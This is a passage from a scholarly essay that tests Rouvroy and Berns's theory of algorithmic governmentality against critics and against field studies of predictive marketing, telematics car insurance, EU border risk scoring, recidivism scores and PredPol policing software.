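Rouvroy and Berns partly attributed the break with the statistical average to the new systems' ability to teach themselves. Reigeluth (2018), in *La prédiction algorithmique comme activité sociale*, quotes this hypothesis without judging whether it is correct. He objects that it reduces the norms at work in society to what people say about self-learning machines. A theorist who takes this talk at face value will picture a technical norm as a programme written in advance and carried out by the machine. Politics then seems to vanish, because no one has to make a decision that others could dispute.

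Reigeluth thinks machine learning fits this picture particularly badly. Engineers use it when they cannot write down the function they want and have to derive it from data. Even they can only partly foresee how the resulting system will behave. Borrowing a phrase from Simondon, he says such machines have a "margin of indetermination", and he looks to that margin for room to invent new behaviour.

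He gives the example of opening a door. People normally press the handle out of habit, without thinking. If the door sticks, opening it becomes a problem that calls for invention, and they vary the force and order of their movements until something works. A clerk who gets an absurd result from a scoring system might be in a similar position.

Rouvroy had considered a related objection the year before Reigeluth, in *La vie n'est pas donnée*. She imagines someone objecting that learning machines don't preserve the existing state of affairs, since they adjust to whatever is new. She answers, as she and Berns had in 2013, that each case that doesn't fit the model only improves it.

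Her answer counters the claim that learning makes these systems open to change. It is weaker against Reigeluth, who argues that people have to deal with a machine's unexpected behaviour. Which of them is right in a given case probably depends on who notices the misfit. People have no problem to solve if the system corrects itself overnight, but they do if a clerk has to explain the result to an angry applicant.

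The same essay partly provides the closer look at machines that Reigeluth wants. Rouvroy writes that algorithms always have a point of view, which depends on where the sensors are, which data developers train the algorithms on, how people supervise the learning and what threshold a correlation must meet to count as interesting. She asks critics to examine these choices for the strategies that people have built into the system, whereas Reigeluth is interested in behaviour that nobody planned.

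### How much of it is new

In *The Ghost in the Legal Machine*, Harkens (2018) questions whether algorithmic governmentality is new. Rouvroy had contrasted it, in *The end(s) of critique*, with neoliberal government, which extends market calculation to the rest of life and produces the kind of subjects it needs. Harkens sees no contrast, arguing that neoliberalism needs people only to take part in the market with a little knowledge of themselves, accurate or not, and that algorithms are ideal for this. They allow what the sociologists Peter Miller and Nikolas Rose call "government at a distance", in which calculations made in one place guide what people do in another. An insurer, for instance, can put a recording device in a car and charge careful drivers less. Harkens treats algorithms as instruments that any political programme could use.

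Rouvroy had already moved some way towards this view in her 2016 article on capitalism and neoliberalism, which offers answers she calls preliminary and "definitively uncertain". She concludes that algorithmic governmentality both radicalises capitalism and neoliberalism and protects them, much as an immune system protects a body. It radicalises them by speeding up circulation. Data cut off from context can move as freely as money, and producing numbers becomes an aim in itself. It protects them by shutting out whatever might interrupt this circulation, including people who decline to do what they are capable of doing.

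The article even says that algorithmic governmentality produces subjectivities of its own. Each individual becomes endlessly comparable and competes with everyone else over tiny pieces of data, with no shared idea of merit or need to limit the competition. This individual resembles the market participant Harkens describes. In the interview of the same year, Rouvroy said explicitly that the algorithmic turn gives neoliberal policies particularly powerful tools rather than breaking with them. Harkens's objection therefore holds against the earlier essay but is much weaker against Rouvroy's later work.

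They still differ over how the governing works. Rouvroy's example of neoliberal thinking is the economist Gary Becker's theory of human capital, in which people treat their education and health as investments. A government that thinks this way has an interest in people's lives. She argues that algorithmic governmentality has no such interest and is indifferent to ageing and exhaustion. The example of the insured driver supports Harkens, since the driver knows about the device and has a reason to brake gently. In Rouvroy's example from *La vie n'est pas donnée*, by contrast, a lender rates applicants by how many people who use the same kinds of shops or online forums fail to repay. Applicants can hardly invest in a quality that nobody has told them about, and she notes that those who run such systems would ideally prefer people not to know about the profiling, because they might adjust their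 behaviour and spoil the results.

Rouvroy also traces part of what she describes to much older practices. In the 2016 interview, she recalls Foucault's history of the clinic, in which doctors stopped asking patients "What is the matter with you?" and began to ask "Where does it hurt?" The patient's story became at most another symptom. Genetics then drew attention away from the visible body, and big data, she argues, takes both changes further. By her own account, then, disregard for what people say about themselves is not new, so her claim of absolute novelty has to rest on pre-emption.

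Ouellet (2021), in *Pour une théorie critique de la gouvernance algorithmique et de l’intelligence artificielle*, accepts most of Rouvroy's description but traces its history back to the large corporations of the early twentieth century, whose marketing departments studied consumers to sell them what the factories produced. After the Second World War, the American military paid for much of the work in cybernetics, the science of control through feedback. Later, companies bought "expert systems" that split office workers' decisions into steps, as Frederick Taylor's followers had done with manual labour. Ouellet prefers the term "algorithmic governance", partly because "governance" and "cybernetics" share a Greek root that refers to steering a ship. If this history is right, managers were taking decisions away from people well before big data.

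### Whether people can still criticise it

Rouvroy told the seminar that a norm built into people's surroundings can no longer be contested in court, because nobody can disobey it and bring a case. Harkens replies that critics can attack errors in the predictions, and that Rouvroy gave up this line of criticism when she set aside whether predictions are valid.

The main example is a real version of her judge. In Broward County, Florida, a private company called Northpointe supplied the courts with scores for defendants' risk of reoffending. A high score could lead to higher bail or a longer sentence. The scores came from 137 questions, none about race, but the company refused to disclose how it calculated them. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, compared the scores with what defendants did over the next two years, the period the company had chosen as its benchmark. The software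 had wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, and it had more often given white defendants mistakenly low scores.

The case counts against two parts of Rouvroy's account. People wrote the 137 questions, so there are categories that others can dispute. The errors also became public and caused an argument, whereas Rouvroy and Berns would have expected the system to absorb them. But ProPublica could find the errors only because enough people with high scores had been free to prove the software wrong. If the courts had locked all of them up, nobody would have known about the errors, which was Rouvroy's point about pre-emption.

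But journalists exposed the errors, not a court. Harkens puts more hope in the creativity of lawyers. A lawyer might let the other side introduce algorithmic evidence, then attack its accuracy at trial. But Harkens also explains that lawyers may prefer to use such evidence themselves because it saves time and impresses a court, and precedent could then entrench the practice. The article is conceptual and calls for fieldwork with lawyers, judges and defendants, so it shows that legal criticism is possible but not how often it happens.

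Rouvroy's defence of the court hearing leads to a different complaint from ProPublica's. If Northpointe had corrected its software until it made the same mistakes equally often for Black and white defendants, that would have answered ProPublica's complaint but not Rouvroy's, because a defendant could still go to prison without anyone having listened to their explanation.

Ouellet comes close to saying that people stop reflecting altogether, writing that repetition and echo are replacing reflection in public debate and citing Rouvroy for the claim that people can no longer argue about the gap between a norm and a fact. Weiskopf and Hansen (2023), in *Algorithmic Governmentality and the Space of Ethics*, disagree with this kind of conclusion. They examined facial recognition, drones and "people analytics", the use of data to manage staff. They found that these technologies have huge implications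 for people's ability to reflect and take responsibility, but that the room for ethical conduct changes rather than vanishes. Automated decisions and opaque software close it down, but people open it up again when they resist or expose the values and interests behind a system. A conference version of the paper was titled *Metrics, Algorithmic Governmentality and the (Shrinking) Space of Ethics*, but the published title omits "shrinking".

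Weiskopf and Hansen attribute the view they reject to "some literatures". Rouvroy's 2014 statement would be an example of that view. Her 2016 explanation, that people have fewer occasions to become subjects, is compatible with Weiskopf and Hansen's finding.

Ouellet would resist the charge of totalisation itself. Ouellet argues that critical theorists have to think of society as a whole, because researchers who study one technology at a time lose sight of the domination that connects those technologies. Rouvroy could use this argument to defend the scale of her claims. But a description of the whole still has to fit the cases it covers, and her statement about the elimination of the subject does not fit the judge who fears being blamed for a release.

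## Whether studies of algorithms in use bear it out

Rouvroy's best-known examples are an invented ticket price, an Amazon patent and things an insurer might do. They leave her open to the complaint that she built her concept from philosophy and the data industry's promises, without watching anyone use an algorithm. Kotras, in *Dans les coulisses du data marketing*, names Rouvroy and Berns, along with Zuboff, as theorists of the alienation or even the dissolution of the individual. Kotras proposes instead to study algorithmic calculation as ordinary work that teams do with particular tools and procedures.

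Field studies can test three claims. The first is that profiles replace older categories such as age and occupation, which people can recognise and dispute. The second is that organisations now govern people as individuals instead of as members of groups. The third is that decisions no longer involve human judgement.

Rouvroy qualifies the claim about individuals. In the talk she published with Stiegler, she said that Big Data sorts people in large numbers without regard to any of them individually. But she also expected profiles to multiply until they surround each person "like a second skin", and she imagined insurers charging each person according to their own risk.

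### Profiles and older categories

In *Mass personalization* (2020), Kotras studied how specialist firms, and data scientists inside large companies, use machine learning to predict what customers will do. Kotras argues that predictive marketing succeeds partly because the people who run it build in what the company already knew about its customers. On this account, if a supermarket had long sorted its shoppers into students, young families and pensioners, its data scientists would be likely to use those categories instead of having the software find its own.

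This finding counts against Rouvroy and Berns's description of data mining as free of prior sorting, but not against their complaint that customers cannot see the profile.

Car insurance allows a closer look because insurers have long used explicit categories and can now record how people drive. For *From pool to profile* (2020), Cevolini and Esposito read actuarial research and insurers' internal reports, interviewed managers and examined policies on sale in Europe and the United States. In the typical policy they describe, the driver installs a black box that records speed, braking, cornering and night driving. The insurer converts the records into points and then into a score, often shown as a colour, which it sends the driver every month. A high score earns cash back on fuel or a discount at renewal, and the only penalty for a low score is losing that reward.

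Cevolini and Esposito found that insurers use driving data alongside the driver's age and sex and the power of the engine, rather than replacing those factors. Some researchers expect driving data to replace them eventually, though this had not happened when Cevolini and Esposito wrote. Such a change would let European insurers get around the law that forbids them to set prices by gender, and it would be a clear case of a profile displacing a category that people had fought over.

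The new data may also be less informative to insurers than it seems. Carrier Management (2026), a trade publication, reports a 2025 study of around 100,000 Italian policyholders. In some of the study's analyses, harsh braking at first appeared to indicate risk, but it was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for distance driven. People who drive farther tend to brake hard more often and have more opportunities to crash. The article adds that insurers of commercial vehicles already use information such as the client's trade and business hours to estimate how much, where and when a vehicle travels. It concludes that recording the driving is valuable but only an incremental improvement.

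Rouvroy's claim has better support at Europe's borders. Petersmann and Van Den Meerssche examined the European Commission's plans for artificial intelligence in border control, the law behind ETIAS, a new travel authorisation system, and two EU-funded experiments that turned data about travellers into risk scores. One of the Commission's documents proposes sorting applications by a similarity that the software has learned, without defining all the groups beforehand. Petersmann and Van Den Meerssche call such a group a "cluster". Its members are similar across many measurements taken together, but they need not share a nationality, an occupation or anything else they would recognise. The group can change when new data arrive.

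Travellers in the same cluster do not know they belong together, so they could hardly organise around the cluster as people have around official categories. This makes Rouvroy's argument about contestation more precise.

Yet the older categories persist here too. ETIAS looks for security, illegal immigration and epidemic risks, which legislators wrote into the regulation. The Commission specifies those risks partly from records of people who overstayed or whom border guards turned back, so past official decisions shape the profile. Petersmann and Van Den Meerssche themselves say that algorithmic sorting does not displace earlier ways of governing, and that officials routinely discard patterns that conflict with existing rules.

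Their evidence is mostly strategies, legislation and descriptions of experiments, and ETIAS was still under construction when they wrote. It shows more about what European institutions intend than about what happens to travellers. Canada already uses an algorithm to triage visa applications, and *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) uses that system to study asymmetries in institutional accountability and in how people collectively make sense of it.

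Petersmann and Van Den Meerssche also disagree with Rouvroy about what to do. They count her among the critics who want to protect a reflective human subject, and they object that colonial powers defined that subject in a way that excluded other people. Drawing on Black studies, they look for resistance in remaining illegible to the system. The objection is somewhat unfair to Rouvroy, who calls the autonomous subject a useful fiction. But it does identify a difference, because she wants institutions to hear people out, while some people may be safer if institutions know nothing about them.

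### Governing people one by one

Rouvroy gave the seminar an example of individual pricing. She suggested that life insurers could search social media and mailing lists for customers who are victims of domestic violence, which would be quite easy because online forums are full of people asking for help. The insurers could then charge these customers more for their higher risk of dying early, or refuse to cover them. She granted that the principle is rational, since everyone would pay for their own risk, but she objected that a society ought to share the risk of becoming a victim.

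In *Personalization as a promise*, Barry and Charpentier (2020) explain that insurers traditionally shared statisticians' aggregate viewpoint, which revealed regularities that nobody could see in individual cases. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones. Cevolini and Esposito point out that people have a reason to pay into the same pool when neither they nor the insurer can tell who will be unlucky. If prediction became accurate enough, low-risk customers would not need the pool and high-risk customers could not afford it.

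Insurers have moved much less in this direction than Rouvroy's example implies. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (2022) cites Barry and Charpentier, among others, as finding that pricing models had not changed significantly and that new products had not got beyond pilot experiments. Cevolini and Esposito report that insurers had not yet applied predictive algorithms to pricing itself.

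The most direct test comes from France, where attempts to transform car insurance pricing with Big Data failed. In *The revolution that did not happen* (2022), François and Voldoire compare three explanations for the failure: insurers were too set in their ways, had moral or political scruples, or made a deliberate choice. Scruples played only a secondary part. The insurers experimented with the devices and concluded that Big Data pricing would not be profitable in the short or medium term.

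Charpentier and Vamparys (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Personalization of Insurance*, list eight obstacles to personalised cover:

- the collective nature of insurance
- the entrenched beliefs of some companies
- difficulties in collecting data and using them for pricing
- insurers' limited interest in new models
- customers' reluctance to accept connected devices
- the difficulty of explaining a price
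- inertia among insurers
- ethical and social objections

Several of these obstacles would have surprised a reader of Rouvroy. She and Berns had argued that data collection gives people little occasion to object, but some customers have evidently objected by refusing to have a device in the car. The need to explain a price also suggests that somebody still expects a reason. But some of the obstacles could weaken as devices get cheaper or managers retire, and the article's subtitle leaves open whether personalisation has failed or is only delayed.

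ESSEC Metalab, a research centre at a French business school, describes a driver in the United States named Dahl whose car insurance premium rose for no reason he could see. Other insurers also quoted him high prices. Eventually an agent hinted that his Chevrolet was the cause. Dahl used consumer data law to obtain a 258-page file from the data broker LexisNexis. The file listed 640 trips over six months, with the start time, distance, and number of hard brakes and rapid accelerations. General Motors had been sharing the data through the car's built-in connection, and an algorithm had flagged him as a higher risk.

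This is very close to what Rouvroy and Berns described. Dahl left traces without handing them over, successive insurers saw the file, and nobody asked why he had braked. The file also counted hard brakes, although in the Italian study these added no information for insurers once distance was known. One driver's case can't show how common the practice is. But an insurer that buys data from a carmaker doesn't have to persuade customers to accept a device, as the French insurers did.

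Kotras found that companies do not always target unique individuals in their marketing. Their predictions rest on calculations over massive datasets, and the people who run them deliberately de-personalise the process at certain points, which Kotras considers one of the keys to its success. The finding conflicts with the industry's decades-old promise of one-to-one selling. It counts less against Rouvroy and Berns, since the profiles they describe already draw on many people.

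In *Algorithmic Reason*, Aradau and Blanke (2022) think the choice between individuals and groups is misleading. They draw on official documents, patents, trade exhibitions and their own technical analysis of apps, and their cases include intelligence agencies, humanitarian organisations and Spotify. In their account, algorithms break a population down into tiny pieces of data and recombine them, so an organisation can address one person and a whole population through the same operation. Mignot-Mahdavi's review of the book, *Anti-Solutionism and Anti-Formalism in Global Algorithmic Governance Studies* (2024), replies that wanting detailed knowledge of every person in a population strengthens the distinction instead of overcoming it. The review adds that this ambition isn't new, and refers to Foucault's history of the prison.

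Aradau and Blanke credit Rouvroy with what may be the first use of the phrase "algorithmic reason". They place her and Berns among the writers who emphasise rupture, and report that the two see algorithmic governmentality as highly depoliticising. Aradau and Blanke want to avoid such "narratives of loss". They find people arguing about algorithms in parliaments, in courts and among the engineers who build them, so they regard the results as deeply political.

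### Where human judgement goes

Rouvroy's example of judgement disappearing is a customs officer who suspects fraud and has to weigh up the person at the desk. Rouvroy told the seminar that many European projects aimed to replace this evaluation with automatic detection.

The policing software PredPol looks like a similar replacement. A Californian start-up launched it in 2012 to help police patrols predict where crimes would soon happen, using a method borrowed from seismology. The company held that a burglary makes further burglaries nearby more likely, much as an earthquake sets off aftershocks, which can set off more. In *Who Benefits from the Crime?* (2016), Benbouzid doubted that this explained the product's success. PredPol would not disclose its algorithm, so Benbouzid turned to David Marsan, the French seismologist whose work had influenced it. Marsan spent a week testing his own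 version on burglary data from Chicago.

In Marsan's best model, contagion between burglaries accounted for only 1.7 per cent of later events. Marsan strongly doubted that such models could outperform a simple map of where burglaries had been frequent. The models also assume that the pattern stays the same over time, but Chicago's burglaries were distributed differently in 2015 than in 2014. The test does not show how PredPol's own software performed, since its algorithm may have differed from Marsan's, but it weakens the company's claim that earthquake science gave it an advantage.

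Benbouzid attributes the sales to marketing. At launch, PredPol offered police forces a 60 per cent discount, and in return they agreed to promote the product. Journalists then had no trouble finding satisfied police chiefs.

The software also helped those chiefs supervise their officers. It tracked patrol cars by GPS and displayed each risky area as a red square, which turned blue after a patrol had passed through and green once the officers had spent enough time there, for example five per cent of a working day. Managers could check at a glance whether officers were doing their preventive rounds. The officers lost some discretion over where to drive, while their superiors remained free to decide on tactics. Foucault would have recognised this as discipline. It depends on officers knowing that their managers are watching the map, so explaining it doesn't require a theory of power without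 subjects.

Marsan's notes are also relevant to Rouvroy and Berns's argument that every departure from a profile improves it. Forecasts don't affect earthquakes, but burglars may respond to the patrols by going elsewhere, which would make the old data a worse guide to future burglaries.

The harm Benbouzid identifies also differs from the one Rouvroy worries about, because it falls on people who have no profile. PredPol relied mainly on crimes that victims had reported. Some victims do not go to the police, because they expect no help or think the matter too small, so their neighbourhoods would look safer in the data than they were. If patrols followed the software strictly, these people would get less protection.

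Automation has more clearly displaced human judgement in actuarial work. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* explains that machine learning can automate the choice of which variables matter, which actuaries' own prejudices used to influence. Rouvroy's worry applies well here, since a company may have trouble justifying a choice that none of its staff made. Cevolini and Esposito give the example of a mother who drives at night to collect her son from a club, on roads where drunk drivers often cause accidents. She is being careful, but a policy that penalises night driving would treat her as careless because the score does not record why she went out.

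With the same monthly score, however, insurers ask drivers to think about how they drive. One American policy advises them to brake gently, avoid late nights and "drive less overall". Cevolini and Esposito fear that such advice will discourage people from doing things that insurance used to make possible. That would seriously restrict what Rouvroy calls virtuality by giving people reasons to act differently.

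### What platform users want from their profiles

For *Algorithmic Governmentality, Digital Sovereignty, and Agency Affordances*, Pop Stefanija's team studied profiling from the perspective of the people profiled. They had 47 master's students spend three months in 2020 finding out what one of eight platforms, including Facebook, Netflix and Tinder, had inferred about them. The students used their right of access under the GDPR and recorded their findings in a structured diary. They also drew two portraits, one of how they saw themselves and one of the person the platform had inferred.

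The students reported that they had no control over their data or what the algorithms made of them, and no way to disagree. This fits Rouvroy and Berns's account of the statistical double. The team then coded 159 things that the students said they would need to act for themselves. On data, the students most often wanted to be able to delete it. On algorithms, they most often wanted to state their own preferences instead of having a platform infer them, and 68 per cent wanted to know how automated decisions were made.

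The study applies Rouvroy's concept rather than testing it. The students were taking a course on data and privacy, and the researchers asked them in the diary what they needed for agency, then used her theory to interpret the answers. The study nevertheless shows that a legal right and some help from a teacher gave the students an occasion for recalcitrance, which her theory makes hard to see. Most of them had never requested their data before, and once they did, they found plenty to object to. The help mattered because platforms often supplied files in formats or legal language that a layperson could not read. Pop Stefanija's team therefore propose building ways to object into the platforms, such as a clearly visible tab on the home screen where users can reach all their data.

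### Big Data ideology as a defence

Rouvroy has an answer to critics who say that data scientists do not work as she describes. She told the seminar that she wanted to distinguish what data scientists do from Big Data ideology. According to that ideology, nobody has selected or ranked the data, so nobody can complain of being singled out. She said that people who work with the data every day do not necessarily believe this, and pointed out that producing even "raw" data is sophisticated work. She also called her own contrast between a science that seeks causes and one that merely finds correlations a "caricature".

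Rouvroy did not invent this ideology. Stiegler reminded the seminar of Chris Anderson's 2008 essay in *Wired*, which announced that correlations had made theory obsolete. If she is criticizing the belief Anderson expressed, Kotras's study of marketers does not undermine her argument, because it shows that the belief is false, as she already thought.

But Rouvroy and Berns also make claims about what the systems do, such as that data mining proceeds without prior hypotheses. Kotras's findings and those from insurance count against this claim. The defence protects Rouvroy's criticism of the ideology but narrows the theory, because it gives up the assumption that power now generally works as the ideology says.

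The narrower theory still has something to explain, since a false belief can change what institutions do. Police forces bought PredPol, for example, partly because its makers presented it as hard science. Aradau and Blanke make a similar observation about software that Chicago's police used to assess the risk posed by particular people. Evaluators concluded that it did not work, but companies kept selling predictive policing.

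This is also the best support for Rouvroy's decision to set aside whether predictions are valid. At the seminar, she said that algorithmic hypotheses need not be verified to be "operational", and Dahl faced the higher premium whether or not he was a dangerous driver. Harkens objects that setting validity aside deprives critics of a good argument.

Rouvroy cannot ignore whether predictions are useful to the organisations that pay for them, because that affects how far algorithmic governmentality spreads. Police could keep using PredPol despite doubts about its forecasts because it helped managers supervise patrols. The French insurers found no such second use for their black boxes, and most of their customers kept paying prices based on the old categories.
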